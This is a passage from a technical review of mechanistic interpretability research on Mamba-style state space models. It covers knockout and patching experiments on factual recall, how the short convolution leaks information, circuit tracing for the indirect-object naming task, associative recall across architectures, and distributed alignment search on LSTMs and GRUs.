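The more serious problem comes from the short convolution, which spans four tokens in Mamba-2.8b. If $a_k$ is its input at token $k$, then

$$x_k = \text{SiLU}(w_0 a_k + w_1 a_{k-1} + w_2 a_{k-2} + w_3 a_{k-3} + b),$$

where $\text{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$ is the nonlinearity that follows the convolution. The content of $a_k$ therefore also enters $x_{k+1}$, $x_{k+2}$ and $x_{k+3}$, and subtracting $M_{q,k}x_k$ leaves those three copies in place.

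Suppose each word in "Beats Music is owned by" is one token, and a researcher stops "by" from reading anything that "Beats" and "Music" wrote to the state. Information from "Music" still reaches "by", because "by" reads the writes at "is" and "owned", which both contain some of it. "Music" is also only three tokens before "by", so the convolution carries its information there directly, without using the recurrent state. That information then affects the step size, the read vector and the value of $x$ at "by".

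To close these routes by subtraction, a researcher would have to know how much of each later $x$ comes from $a_k$, but there is no unique answer because the SiLU is nonlinear. Suppose two tokens each contribute 1 to the sum inside the SiLU, so the output is $\text{SiLU}(2) = 1.76$. Removing either token reduces the output to $\text{SiLU}(1) = 0.73$, a drop of 1.03. If each token's share were 1.03, the two shares would add up to 2.06, which is more than the total output.

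Researchers have used approximations to map token influence in Mamba. *LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) applies the SiLU to each token's part separately. In the example, this gives each token 0.73, and the shares add up to 0.30 less than the total. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Zimerman, Ali and Wolf, 2024) holds the factor $\sigma(2) = 0.88$ fixed, which gives each token 0.88. These shares add up to the total, but the fixed factor was computed from both tokens, so subtracting one token's share doesn't fully remove its influence.

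The approximation can be poor. In a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers, Pitorro and Treviso measured an average error of 0.21 in the lowest third of the layers and 0.57 in the highest third. When they removed the SiLU and continued training, the error fell to zero and a standard translation-quality score hardly changed (83.3, compared with 83.4). The subtraction is therefore exact in the modified model, but results from it might not hold for the original.

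Sharma and colleagues tried the simple subtraction in Mamba-2.8b and found that the model could often still refer to the blocked token when it copied text or recalled a fact. They describe these as initial experiments and give no rates, so the results don't show how much information still gets through.

The nonlinearity rules out an exact subtraction, but a researcher could still recompute the layer, since its output at $q$ is a function of the inputs $a_1, \dots, a_q$. The researcher could run the layer a second time with $a_k$ replaced by an average value, use that result only at token $q$, and keep the normal output at every other token. This would block both routes from $k$ to $q$ within the layer and remove $a_k$'s effect on the decay. It would roughly double the layer's computation, which seems acceptable for short factual prompts.

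### Blocking everything a token sends forward

As a less selective substitute, Sharma and colleagues replaced $a_k$, before the convolution, with its average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. This stops token $k$'s content from reaching any later token in that layer by either route. They did this in windows of ten layers for 700 facts from six relations, and measured the relative change in the probability of the right answer.

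Blocking the subject tokens lowered the probability in two separate ranges of layers. The first was the earliest layers, where the model presumably has to combine the parts of a name. The second was layers 43 to 48, where patching the recurrence's output at the last token also had strong effects. Blocking the non-subject tokens lowered the probability by up to 50% in the early-middle layers. Sharma and colleagues see the same overall flow of information here as Geva and colleagues found in transformers.

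They also blocked only the subject's last token. This mattered less in the earliest layers, apparently because later layers could compensate. The effect peaked around layers 20 and 21. From layer 30 onward, the curve followed the one for the whole subject, but the effect was weaker. One likely reason is that the last token isn't always the most informative, as with "Tower" in "Eiffel Tower".

This experiment can't establish that the prompt's last token reads the subject directly. In "Michael Jordan professionally played", replacing $a$ at "Jordan" also stops information about the subject from reaching "professionally". The answer might get worse because "played" no longer reads "Jordan", or because "professionally" normally picks up the information and passes it on. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they can't make strong claims about the last token for this reason. When they block the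 last token, the prompt has no later tokens, so the intervention only changes how that token reads the state and what it adds.

The replacement also damages the blocked token's own processing. The convolution's output at "Jordan" determines $C$ there, and so what the layer reads about "Michael". Sharma and colleagues interpret the effect around layers 20 and 21 as a sign that Mamba needs to have recognised the full subject by that depth. That seems plausible, but the dip would then be evidence about processing at "Jordan", not about a transfer to later tokens.

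### Cutting single links in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba

Endy and colleagues returned to the single entry $M_{q,k}$, setting it to zero in every channel in windows of nine layers, with the prompt's last token as $q$. They compared Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba (a 7-billion-parameter model of the Mamba-1 type) with GPT-2, using 672 facts that all four models complete correctly. Because the facts are the same for every model, differences between the curves can't come from differences in the questions.

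| Source blocked from reaching the last token | Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba | Mamba-2 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject tokens | Clear drop in late-middle layers | Clear drop in late-middle layers | Clear drop in late-middle layers |
| Relation tokens | Drop in later layers, then a sharp rise | Drop in later layers, then a rise | Large drop in the earliest layers, fading higher up |
| First token | Little effect | Little effect | Strong effect |
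| The last token itself | Drop, then a sharp rise near the top | No comparable effect | Little effect |

The subject result is the most consistent, appearing in smaller versions of Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and GPT-2, and in several Llama 3 and Mistral transformers. In the Mamba models, the sensitive layers are roughly 70% of the way up the network. In Mamba-2.8b, that is around layer 45, close to the range that Sharma and colleagues found by a different method.

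The first-token result probably reflects the softmax. Attention weights must add up to 1, so when no token is relevant to a head, the weight often goes to the first token. Blocking that token forces the weight onto other tokens and disturbs the output, even if the first token carried no information about the fact. An SSM has no such constraint, and the corresponding entries can all be small at once. The same intervention therefore measures somewhat different things in the two architectures.

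GPT-2 is also a narrow baseline for "the transformer pattern", because transformer families can differ. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLPs to recall at the subject's last token, which reverses the usual finding. That result concerns processing at the subject, not the transfer of information to the prompt's last token.

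### Why the transformer-like pattern doesn't settle the leakage question

Endy and colleagues respond to Sharma and colleagues' concern by pointing out that their straightforward implementation reproduces what researchers see in transformers. This shows that the recurrence carries information the models need, but not that the convolution carries none. If a knockout blocked only 60% of the transfer in every layer, the curve would probably dip in the same place, but less deeply. The two findings are therefore compatible, since a model can often still refer to a blocked token even when the knockout lowers the probability it gives the right answer.

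In their discussion of limitations, Endy and colleagues list the convolution among the "token-independent operations" that knockout can't explain. The gate is token-independent because it depends only on the current token's residual stream, but the convolution mixes four tokens. When a researcher blocks the whole subject, the convolution still carries information from the subject's last token into the next three tokens. This leak matters because the patching experiments found the strongest early effects at that last token. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso observed that the convolution in one Mamba layer moves names one position forward, which suggests that trained models use this route.

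The convolution may have affected the results for relation tokens. Sharma and colleagues found that non-subject tokens mattered in the early-middle layers, while Endy and colleagues found that the Mamba models depended on relation tokens only in later layers. Relation tokens usually come right before the last token, within reach of its convolution. In "Beats Music is owned by", zeroing the entries for "is" and "owned" leaves both words in the convolution's output at "by". The single-entry knockout could therefore miss an early dependence on the relation, even if replacing $a_k$, as Sharma and colleagues did, reveals it.

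Another explanation for the disagreement is that replacing $a_k$ also stops the relation tokens from passing information to one another, so the early dip might reflect how the model assembles the relation before sending it to the last token. The recomputation described above could separate these explanations, because it would block the convolution to the last token but let the other tokens exchange information. If early layers became important under that intervention, the apparent difference in when Mamba and GPT-2 move relation information would be at least partly an artefact. The difference between the results of the recomputation and those of the single-entry knockout would also measure the leak.

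Until someone runs that comparison, a drop in the answer's probability is stronger evidence than no drop. A drop shows that the blocked entries mattered, but without one, the information might still have taken the other route.

### Slow and fast channels

Endy and colleagues also tested which channels carry the subject's information. Each channel has a learned base rate of decay, which the step size speeds up or slows down at each token. The researchers called the third of channels with the slowest base rates "context-dependent" and the third with the fastest "context-independent". They then blocked the subject's route to the last token in one group at a time. Blocking the slow group had nearly the same effect as blocking all channels, while blocking the fast group had little or no effect.

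Much of this follows from the definition of $M_{q,k}$, which contains the product of all the decay factors between the two tokens. In a fast channel, that product is nearly zero after a few tokens, so setting the entry to zero changes little. This may also explain why the two groups behaved similarly when the blocked source was the relation or the last token itself, since information in the fast channels doesn't decay much over such short distances.

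Blocking only the slowest-decaying third of the channels has nearly the same effect as blocking them all, so the middle third seems to add little. Endy and colleagues nevertheless describe the analysis as correlational. The intervention shows that blocking these channels lowers the answer's probability, but not that slow decay is the reason, because slow channels might also write or read more strongly. Blocking random thirds, or groups with equally large entries at the relevant distance, would test this. Sorting channels by their actual decay on each prompt would also help, since a channel with a slow base rate still decays quickly when its step sizes are large.

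### How many layers to block

Endy and colleagues repeated the knockout with windows of 1 to 15 layers. Small windows generally had weaker effects, with short spikes at particular layers, while large windows gave deeper, smoother curves. The subject's information mattered at about the same layers across window sizes, so the choice of nine layers is unlikely to have created the late-middle dip.

As in the patching experiments, a fixed window distorts comparisons between models of different depths. Nine layers are 37.5% of the smallest Mamba-1 (130 million parameters, 24 layers) but only 14% of Mamba-2.8b. Knockout with a nine-layer window appeared to impair the smallest models much more, but their results looked more like those of the larger models when Endy and colleagues used smaller windows. The nine-layer results therefore don't show that small models rely more heavily on direct transfer.

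Some effects also appear only when blocking covers a wide window of layers. GPT-2's dependence on the first token was barely detectable with one layer blocked and became clear only as the window grew. Because neighbouring layers can compensate for each other, a null result from blocking a single layer is weak evidence that the link is unimportant.

### An answer that becomes nearly certain

In Mamba-1, Endy and colleagues cut the last token's link to itself by setting $M_{q,q}$ to zero in the top nine layers. Surprisingly, the right answer's probability rose to nearly 1, whether it had been high or low before. When they cut the link in one layer at a time, only the last layer produced the rise. They left the explanation to future work.

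Because the intervention is in the last layer, it can't change any later processing of the fact. It only removes one vector from the residual stream just before the model normalises the stream and converts it into a prediction. The layer still processes the last token in part, because the bypass term $D x_q$, the gate and the read vector stay in place.

A likely explanation is that the removed vector normally makes the model less confident in whatever it predicts. Endy and colleagues used only facts that the models complete correctly, so the right answer was always the top prediction, and anything that sharpens the distribution would push its probability towards 1. Suppose the four candidate answers have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Multiplying all the logits by ten raises the first to 0.95 without adding any knowledge about the question. If the removed vector is large, normalising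 the rest of the stream could have a similar effect.

The simplest control is to run the same knockout on facts that the model gets wrong. If the probability of the wrong answer also rises to nearly 1, the effect reflects confidence rather than factual recall. Endy and colleagues repeated their experiments on a separate set of facts for each model, but again included only correct completions. Measuring the effect on ordinary text would also be useful, because sharpening would make almost every prediction more confident and should raise the loss wherever the model's first choice is wrong.

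The last layer may instead suppress the answer specifically. Multiplying the removed vector by the model's output matrix would show which words it makes more or less likely. Researchers could also replace the vector with one from an unrelated prompt. If the replacement brings the probability back to its usual level, the layer is supplying a general correction. Finding that each vector lowers only the answer to its own prompt would suggest that the layer suppresses that answer.

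The rise might also be an artefact of zeroing, which could be tested by replacing the missing term with its average over many prompts. Mamba-2's extra normalisation restores the size of the layer's output after one term is removed, which might explain why Mamba-2 lacks the effect. But that can't be the complete explanation, because Mamba-2's probability also rose when Endy and colleagues blocked the relation tokens in late layers.

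## Tracing circuits for names and for associative recall

A circuit is the smallest part of a model's computation that still performs a task when everything outside it carries information from a corrupted prompt. It explains a behaviour more fully than any single knockout or patch can. To look for one, researchers represent the model as a graph whose nodes are components, such as layers, and whose edges connect one component's output to another's input. A circuit is a subset of these edges, and its faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that it retains.

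Ensign and Garriga-Alonso drew such a graph for mamba-370m. Its 50 nodes are the model's 48 layers, the token embeddings and the final output. The residual stream is a sum, so each node's output enters the input of every later node as a separate term, which gives 1,225 edges.

### Patching a single edge

To patch the edge from layer $i$ to layer $j$, they exchange one term in layer $j$'s input:

$$\text{patched input}_j = \text{input}_j - \text{output}_i + \text{output}_i^*$$

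The asterisk marks the value from the corrupted run. Suppose the embedding contributes 1 to the residual stream and layer 0 adds 2 in the clean run and 5 in the corrupted run. Patching the edge from layer 0 to layer 1 changes layer 1's input from 3 to $3 - 2 + 5 = 6$, while every other layer still receives the 2. Patching layer 0's output itself would have changed the input of all of them. (Layer 1 normalises its input afterwards, so changing one term also rescales the rest.)

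Testing every edge this way takes 1,225 runs per prompt, or 24,500 if the researcher patches each of 20 tokens separately. The search procedure ACDC (automated circuit discovery) also requires a run for every edge, since it works backwards from the output, patching each edge and dropping those whose patch barely changes the result.

Edge attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score all edges at once from two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass, which gives the gradient of the output metric $M$ with respect to each layer's input:

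$$\text{score}_{i \to j} = (\text{output}_i^* - \text{output}_i) \cdot \nabla_{\text{input}_j} M$$

This is accurate only if the metric changes roughly in proportion to the patch. Suppose an edge carries the value 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the metric equals this value up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. Actually patching the edge lowers the metric from 1 to 0, but the slope at the clean value is 0, so the estimated effect is 0. The method also fails completely if the metric is the divergence from the clean run's predictions, because that divergence is at its minimum in the clean run, where every gradient is therefore zero.

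Integrated gradients reduce the problem by averaging the slope at several points between the two values. In the example, the slopes at 2, 1.33, 0.67 and 0 are 0, 0, 1 and 1. Their average of 0.5, multiplied by the change of −2, gives the correct effect of −1. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso use this version and move all the edges towards their corrupted values together, so each edge's score reflects a model in which the other edges are partly corrupted too.

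The estimates can still be poor. In a small transformer that completes Python docstrings, Syed and colleagues found that the plain gradient scores agreed only weakly with real patching ($R^2 = 0.27$) and made effects look about twice as large as they were. The scores were more useful for ranking edges. On two of three tasks, the top-ranked edges matched circuits worked out by hand better than ACDC's edges did. Syed and colleagues recommend using the estimates to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest. *Failure by Interference* (2025), which examines language models' errors with balanced parentheses, tried edge attribution patching but returned to real patches after early trials produced no reasonably faithful circuits. All of this evidence comes from transformers. Mamba multiplies signals by gates and by long products of decay factors, so there is little reason to expect better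 approximations there.

### Scores with and without token positions

The simplest version adds up an edge's scores over all the tokens in the prompt. If an edge helps by 3 at one token and hurts by 3 at another, its total is zero and it drops out of the circuit. An edge with a small effect at every token can also outrank one with a large effect at a single token. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured both problems in GPT-2 Small, a transformer, on the naming task described below. They ranked the edges with and without cancellation between tokens, and the two lists of the top 1% differed in 17.1% of their entries, compared with 3.9% for lists made by the same method on different subsets of the data.

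Ensign and Garriga-Alonso keep a separate score for each token, which works only if the prompts align word for word. Haklay and colleagues relax this requirement by labelling spans of text by their role, so "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another can both count as the subject.

They also add edges between tokens, with separate edges for an attention head's queries, keys and values. The Mamba graph has no such edges. The residual stream never crosses tokens, so all movement between tokens happens inside a node. The graph can therefore show that layer 39 needs its input at one token and that later layers need its output at another, but not which input produced which output.

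### Naming the indirect object

In this task, three friends, say Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, go somewhere together, and then Lauren and Isaac give something to the third. The prompt stops just before the last name, so the answer is "Lucas", the only name that appears once. The smallest Mamba model that performed the task well was mamba-370m, with about 96% accuracy. The task is a standard test case for circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) recounts that earlier researchers traced it to 26 attention heads in seven classes in GPT-2 Small.

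Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used five corruptions. Three replace the answer with a new name, in the first, second or third position. The other two keep the first three names and change one of the two repetitions, so that a different name becomes the answer. The first three corruptions show where the model carries the answer, and the other two show where it registers which names have appeared twice.

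They found the results from prompts with only two names misleading because the task is too simple. They don't go into detail, but a model could use a shortcut. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it can succeed just by avoiding the most recent name. With three names, that shortcut still leaves two candidates, so the model has to keep track of both repetitions.

They scored patches by the normalised logit difference, but took the absolute value of the denominator. The denominator can be negative on prompts that the model gets wrong, and the usual formula would then give a higher score to a patch that makes the answer worse. With the change, the unpatched model scores −1 instead of 1 on prompts where the denominator is negative.

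### Layers 0, 15 and 39

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso ran three experiments to find which layers matter. In the first, they replaced the input of one layer at one token with its value from the corrupted run. Layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects. In the second, they set each layer's output to zero and measured the probability of the right name among four candidates, which is 83% in the intact model. The same two layers again had the largest effects. In the third, they removed layers one at a time, always choosing the least harmful one next, and could remove about half of them with minimal loss of accuracy. The same was true of GPT-2 Small.

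Neither experiment shows much about what layer 0 does for names. The first layer prepares the embeddings for all the others, so removing it should hurt performance on almost any task. In the Qwen hybrid, for example, perplexity rose enormously when a random ablation included the first layer.

The third experiment separates moving information between tokens from processing it in place. The researchers fed the corrupted run's values into the convolution of every layer at every token. This stops details of the clean prompt from passing between tokens through either the convolution or the recurrence. They then restored layers one at a time, each time choosing the layer that raised accuracy most, until accuracy reached about 0.9. They repeated this search for each combination of corruption and sentence template.

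Every set of restored layers included layers 39 and 15, and layer 39 was always added first. Layer 0 was absent from 82% of the sets, so it seems to contribute mostly by processing tokens in place, at least with these prompts. Researchers suspect that the first layer of a transformer joins the parts of words that span several tokens. Every name here was a single token, so the task might not have required this.

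The sets have two limitations. The corrupted prompt has the same template and number of names as the original, so blocked layers can still pass on anything the two prompts share. A greedy search can also miss layers that help only in combination. If two layers raise accuracy by 20 points together but do nothing alone, the search would not favor restoring either one first. The evidence for layer 39 is still strong because that layer appears first under every corruption and the other two experiments agree. The role of layer 15 is still unknown.

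### Names one position late

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso next looked at how long each token's contribution, $\bar B_i x_i$, stays in layer 39's state. They plotted the cosine similarity between this contribution and the state at every other token. The plots showed long horizontal lines, each starting one token after a name.

The researchers warn against relying on these plots because the plots aren't causal, and the pattern also varied with the names. A high similarity means the state still points partly in the direction of an earlier write, but it doesn't show that any later token reads that direction. The researchers used the plots to form a hypothesis, which they then tested by patching.

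The lines might appear because an earlier layer had already moved each name to the next token, or because layer 39's own convolution does so. The convolution multiplies the current token and the preceding ones by separate weights before adding them, so a researcher can patch each of these terms alone. At the token after a name, corrupting the current token's term should matter if an earlier layer moved the name, while corrupting the previous token's term should matter if the convolution did. The effect came from the previous token's term, so layer 39's convolution moves the names.

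They also found that in mamba-370m the convolution weight for the token three places back is always zero, probably because of a bug in the training code. The convolution therefore reaches back only two tokens, which limits how far information can leak around a knockout.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, found the same delay in the smaller mamba-130m, on a different task. They gave the model random sequences in which token A is followed by B and A later appears again, so that B is the likely continuation. They used path patching, which lets a change spread only along chosen routes and holds everything else at its clean value, and traced the answer backwards in three steps:

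- Corrupting layer 17's state just before the second A lowered B's logit by 8 to 10. Layer 20 had a much smaller effect, and the other layers hardly mattered.
- Among the inputs to that state, only the one at the token after B had a substantial effect, lowering the logit by 9 to 17. The input at B itself had none.
- Within that input, the terms for A and for B both mattered. The convolution had combined the pair and written it into the state one token late.

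Wang and colleagues saw the same delay in an early look at the naming task. Neither team knows why it occurs. The convolution at B already covers both A and B, so the model could write the pair there without the delay.

### Replacing one name with another

If layer 39 receives names at the token after each name, changing the input to its recurrence there should change the answer. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso averaged this input over 50 to 100 prompts for each name in each of the five name positions. Overwriting the input with another name's average worked adequately. Subtracting the current name's average and adding the new name's average worked better, and made the logits favour the new name more than 95% of the time.

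The second method probably works better because it keeps whatever else the vector contains. Its success suggests that the difference between two names is close to a fixed vector, which is what the researchers mean by saying the layer represents names linearly. The measure is fairly lenient, since the new name only has to rank above the original one, not above every other word. Like any patch at this point in the layer, the edit also changes how much the layer forgets and what it reads.

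The averages from the first three positions are interchangeable. For example, the average for "John" taken from the second position can replace a name in the first. The circuit may store no position for these names, or it may store one that later parts of the model correct when it is wrong. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso didn't test which explanation is right. A first check could compare the averages of one name at different positions. If they are nearly identical, the circuit stores no position for these names.

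Averages from the first three positions work much worse in the fourth and fifth, where a name appears for the second time. Layer 39's convolution can't produce this difference alone, because a three-token window around the third name is much the same as one around the fifth. Some earlier layer must therefore compare names across the sentence and mark the repeated ones. Layer 15 is an obvious candidate, since every set of restored layers included it, but nobody has tested this.

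Both results would fit a simple scheme in which the first mention of a name adds a vector to the state and the second mention subtracts it. Only the unrepeated name would then remain at the end, and the order of the first three names wouldn't matter. This is speculation, but it would be easy to test by measuring whether the two mentions' updates to the state point in opposite directions.

### Are the weak edges backups?

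Layer 39 seems to pass its result to later layers only at the last token. Corrupting its state matters from one token after the changed name to the end of the prompt, while corrupting its output matters only at the end. However, to reach 85% accuracy, the positional circuit also kept edges from layer 39 to later layers at several earlier tokens, such as "gave", though with very low scores. Removing all of these edges lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 83.8% and the normalised logit difference from 0.877 to 0.873.

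Ensign and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the edges may be spurious, or that other parts of the model may compensate when these edges are patched. The way they built the circuit makes spurious edges likely. They sorted the edges by score and searched for the shortest list of top-ranked edges that reached the target, so the circuit includes every edge ranked above the last one it needs, useful or not. But their scoring method could also detect real backup edges. It partially corrupts all edges at once, so an edge that matters only when the main route is damaged can still score above zero.

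Damaging layer 39's output at the last token and then removing the weak edges could distinguish between these possibilities. Removing the edges should then lower performance by much more than 1.4 points if they are backups, but should still have almost no effect if they are spurious.

The circuit as a whole is also less informative than the one in GPT-2 Small. Nearly every layer before 39 sends information to layer 39 at nearly every name, and most of these edges have no known function. Running ACDC on the version without positions, with finer edges inside each layer, gave a circuit with 88% accuracy on new prompts and again showed the one-token shift. It is still unknown what the layers after 39 do with the result at the last token.

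Checks on such circuits have since become stricter. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) uses edge attribution patching with integrated gradients as a first step, then tests the circuit for sufficiency and necessity, compares it with random edges, and checks that it stays the same across samples. The comparison with random edges would be especially useful for mamba-370m, because a model that can lose half its layers with little harm might also do fairly well with a random subset of its edges.

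### Recalling a value from its key

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, used patching to compare architectures. Their main task, associative recall, presents pairs of keys and values and then repeats one key. After "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the answer is 3. For each experiment, they trained about 200 small models from scratch on documents with 32 pairs, varying the width and learning rate.

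A two-layer model can solve associative recall in two ways. In induction, the first layer copies information about each key onto the value that follows it, and the second layer uses the repeated key (the query) to find the matching value. In direct retrieval, a single layer writes the answer directly to the query's position.

To tell these apart, the researchers corrupted the relevant key in the list, which makes the question unanswerable, and then restored the clean input to the second layer at a single token. If restoring it at the value brings the answer back, the first layer had already moved the key there, which means induction. Success at the query means that the first layer had already retrieved the answer, and success at the key means that the second layer does the whole job. These are the average probabilities of the right answer, in percent, for the widest models:

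| Architecture | Intact | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

Based alternates layers of short convolution with layers of linear attention, DeltaNet is linear attention with the delta rule, and Hyena uses long convolutions. Two other architectures, H3 and BaseConv, failed to learn the task. The results are unusually clear for patching experiments. In each row, patching one position restores almost everything, and patching either of the other two restores nothing. Attention and Based use induction, while the others retrieve directly in the first layer. One narrower Mamba model retrieved in the second layer, so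 the layer can vary between training runs of the same architecture.

### A second look inside the layer

Direct retrieval means only that a single layer performs the task. To find out how, Arora and colleagues varied Mamba's short convolution. Mamba learned the task when the convolution's window covered two or more tokens, but failed almost completely with a one-token window or no convolution. They then corrupted the key again and restored only the convolution's output, at different tokens.

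In nine of the ten Mamba models that performed reasonably well, the first layer's convolution carried the key's information to the next key in the list, one token after the value. The tenth model moved it to the value, in the second layer. The convolution therefore brings key and value together, and the recurrence retrieves the value. Arora and colleagues revised their conclusion to say that Mamba does use induction, with both stages inside one layer. The one-token delay also matches what the other two teams found in Mamba models trained on ordinary text.

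Based does the same two things as Mamba, but its convolution and linear attention are in separate layers. Restoring the input to the second layer therefore intervenes between the two stages in Based but after both in Mamba. Much of the difference between their rows in the table comes from where the layer boundaries fall in each architecture.

The researchers designed a second task, Associative Treecall, to test whether the results depended on keys and values being adjacent. A random grammar generates the text, and the model has to link words that may be several tokens apart, much as "The chicken was eaten by" refers back to "John had chicken". The pattern for each architecture largely held, and Mamba did best. But on this task, Mamba could also learn without its short convolution, reaching 93.4% at the largest width. In the Mamba models without the convolution, restoring the second layer's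 input at the value recovered most of the performance. These models had learned induction across two layers, as a transformer does, because they had no convolution to pair the words.

### What matched interventions add to accuracy

Accuracy alone would have ranked these models without explaining the ranking. The interventions also led to predictions that could be tested by training one-layer models. If Mamba and Hyena need only one layer for associative recall, they should still learn it, while models that use induction across two layers should fail. One-layer Mamba reached 96.25% accuracy, compared with 91.25% for two layers, and Hyena also did slightly better with one layer than with two. Attention and Based failed to learn the task with one layer. These results support the classification more strongly than the patching results alone because they come from separately trained models.

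The interventions don't seem to predict how well a solution generalises. Arora and colleagues withheld some combinations of question and answer from training on the tree task. Attention and Mamba generalised better than most other architectures despite their different mechanisms, so induction across two layers had no clear advantage.

The main difficulty in such comparisons is deciding what counts as the same intervention. "The input to the second layer" is the same place in every model, but the computations before and after it differ between architectures. Matching interventions by function is better, for example by patching whichever component first combines the key with its value, but this requires finding that component in each architecture. Comparisons also need several training runs for each architecture, as the narrow Mamba model that used another layer shows.

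Similar internal features are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism. Wang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that are often easier to interpret, on mamba-130m and a transformer of similar size. They matched each transformer feature with the Mamba feature that was active on the most similar tokens. The average correlation was 0.74, against 0.76 for two transformers that differed only in their random seed, so the architecture makes little difference by this measure. But the best matches were mostly simple features, such as one that responds to a single word, and two models can share such features and still combine them differently. Wang and colleagues also conclude from path patching that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm, but they acknowledge that they compared the two circuits only qualitatively.

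Bick and colleagues similarly found gather and aggregate heads in large pretrained transformers and SSMs. They tested this by keeping only the suspected heads in the last two layers of pruned models and restricting what information those heads could use. Gather heads could combine tokens only within one answer option, and aggregate heads could use only the resulting summaries. The researchers report that this did not reduce accuracy on MMLU. The SSMs needed more aggregate heads. The pruned Llama kept 98% of its MMLU score with one, while Llamba needed two to keep 95% and Falcon-Mamba needed four to keep 86%.

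This seems to contradict the finding that Mamba retrieves within a single layer. Bick and colleagues attribute the difference to the setups, since Arora and colleagues trained shallow models on synthetic tasks. A more specific reason may be that the convolution reaches back only two or three tokens, so it can pair a key with the value next to it but can't summarise a ten-word answer option. A Mamba model has to use its recurrence to summarise the options and a second layer to read the summaries. The models without a convolution did the same on the tree task, and Arora and colleagues suggest that this may explain the induction-like behaviour of Mamba models trained on natural language.

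## Swapping parts of the hidden state to test what it encodes

To test how the hidden state represents a name, researchers use interchange interventions on parts of the state, matching each part to one variable of an algorithm that the network might be following. Swapping the whole state can't show how the name is represented, because it changes everything the state holds at once. Circuit tracing can show at which layer and token a model receives the name, but not how the state represents it.

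### An LSTM tested against a logical algorithm

Geiger and colleagues ran an early version of this test on a bidirectional LSTM and BERT in 2021. Each network had to decide whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither. The proposed algorithm compares matching words and phrases and combines the results step by step into an answer.

In a simplified case, the sentences are "some happy baker eats bread" and "some baker eats bread". The first entails the second because happy bakers are a subset of bakers. Now suppose we replace the relation between "happy baker" and "baker" in the algorithm with the opposite relation, taken from an example in which "baker" comes first, and leave everything else the same. The algorithm's output changes from entailment to neutral, because a baker who eats bread needn't be happy. If some vectors in the network encode this relation, swapping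 them between the two examples should change the network's output in the same way.

For each step of the algorithm, Geiger and colleagues took 1,000 examples that the network had labelled correctly and tried the swap between every pair. They then looked for the largest group in which every swap, in both directions, agreed with the algorithm and at least one swap changed the answer. For almost every step, BERT's group covered a significant number of examples. The LSTM's groups were much smaller.

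This result is weak evidence about recurrent networks because the LSTM got 99.4% of its training examples right but only 46% of its test examples. It had probably memorised the training examples, which doesn't require the algorithm. The test could also fail even if the vector at a chosen word did encode the relation. Geiger and colleagues swapped complete vectors, and in a bidirectional LSTM the vector at "baker" can contain information from anywhere in both sentences. Swapping it may bring along unrelated content that changes the model's prediction.

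### How distributed alignment search works

Swapping single neurons doesn't solve this problem, because a network can spread one variable over many neurons. Suppose a state has two neurons, where the first equals a count plus a phase and the second equals the count minus the phase. In the base run, which receives the swap, the count is 3 and the phase is 1, so the state is (4, 2). In the source run, which supplies the new value, the count is 5 and the phase is −1, so the state is (4, 6).

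We want to give the base run a count of 5 and leave its phase at 1, which would make its state (6, 4). Swapping only the first neuron changes nothing, because it equals 4 in both runs. Swapping only the second gives (4, 6), the complete source state, so the phase changes too. The sum of the neurons is twice the count, and their difference is twice the phase, so replacing the base run's sum of 6 with the source run's 10 and keeping the difference of 2 gives (6, 4).

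Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns new coordinates of this kind from data. Let $R$ be a rotation matrix, and let $D$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each rotated dimension to swap and a 0 for each one to keep. The patched state is

$$h' = R^\top\big[(I-D)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big].$$

The network's weights stay fixed. For each pair of runs, the proposed algorithm gives the output that should follow the swap, and gradient descent adjusts $R$ to make the network produce that output as often as possible. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy on pairs that the search didn't use.

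In an LSTM, DAS has to cover the cell state as well as the hidden state. Swapping every dimension would just continue the source run, so the most informative pairs are those where the algorithm predicts an output that neither run would give alone.

In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) apply DAS to a 16-unit GRU that adds two 4-bit binary numbers, one pair of bits at a time from the right. They test whether the GRU carries ones as people do in written addition. Suppose the base run adds 2 and 1, which produces no carry, and the source run adds 1 and 1, which produces a carry from the lowest bits. If a swap transfers only that carry, the base run's lowest bit stays the same and the run's answer changes from 3 to 5. Copying the source run's answer would give 2 and fail the test.

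The swaps gave the predicted answer for 99.1% of held-out pairs. Half of the weight in this score comes from pairs with the same carry in both runs, where the swap should not change the answer. These pairs help reveal a subspace that contains more than the carry. Chang and colleagues caution that even a high score doesn't prove that the network follows the algorithm exactly.

### GRUs that repeat a sequence

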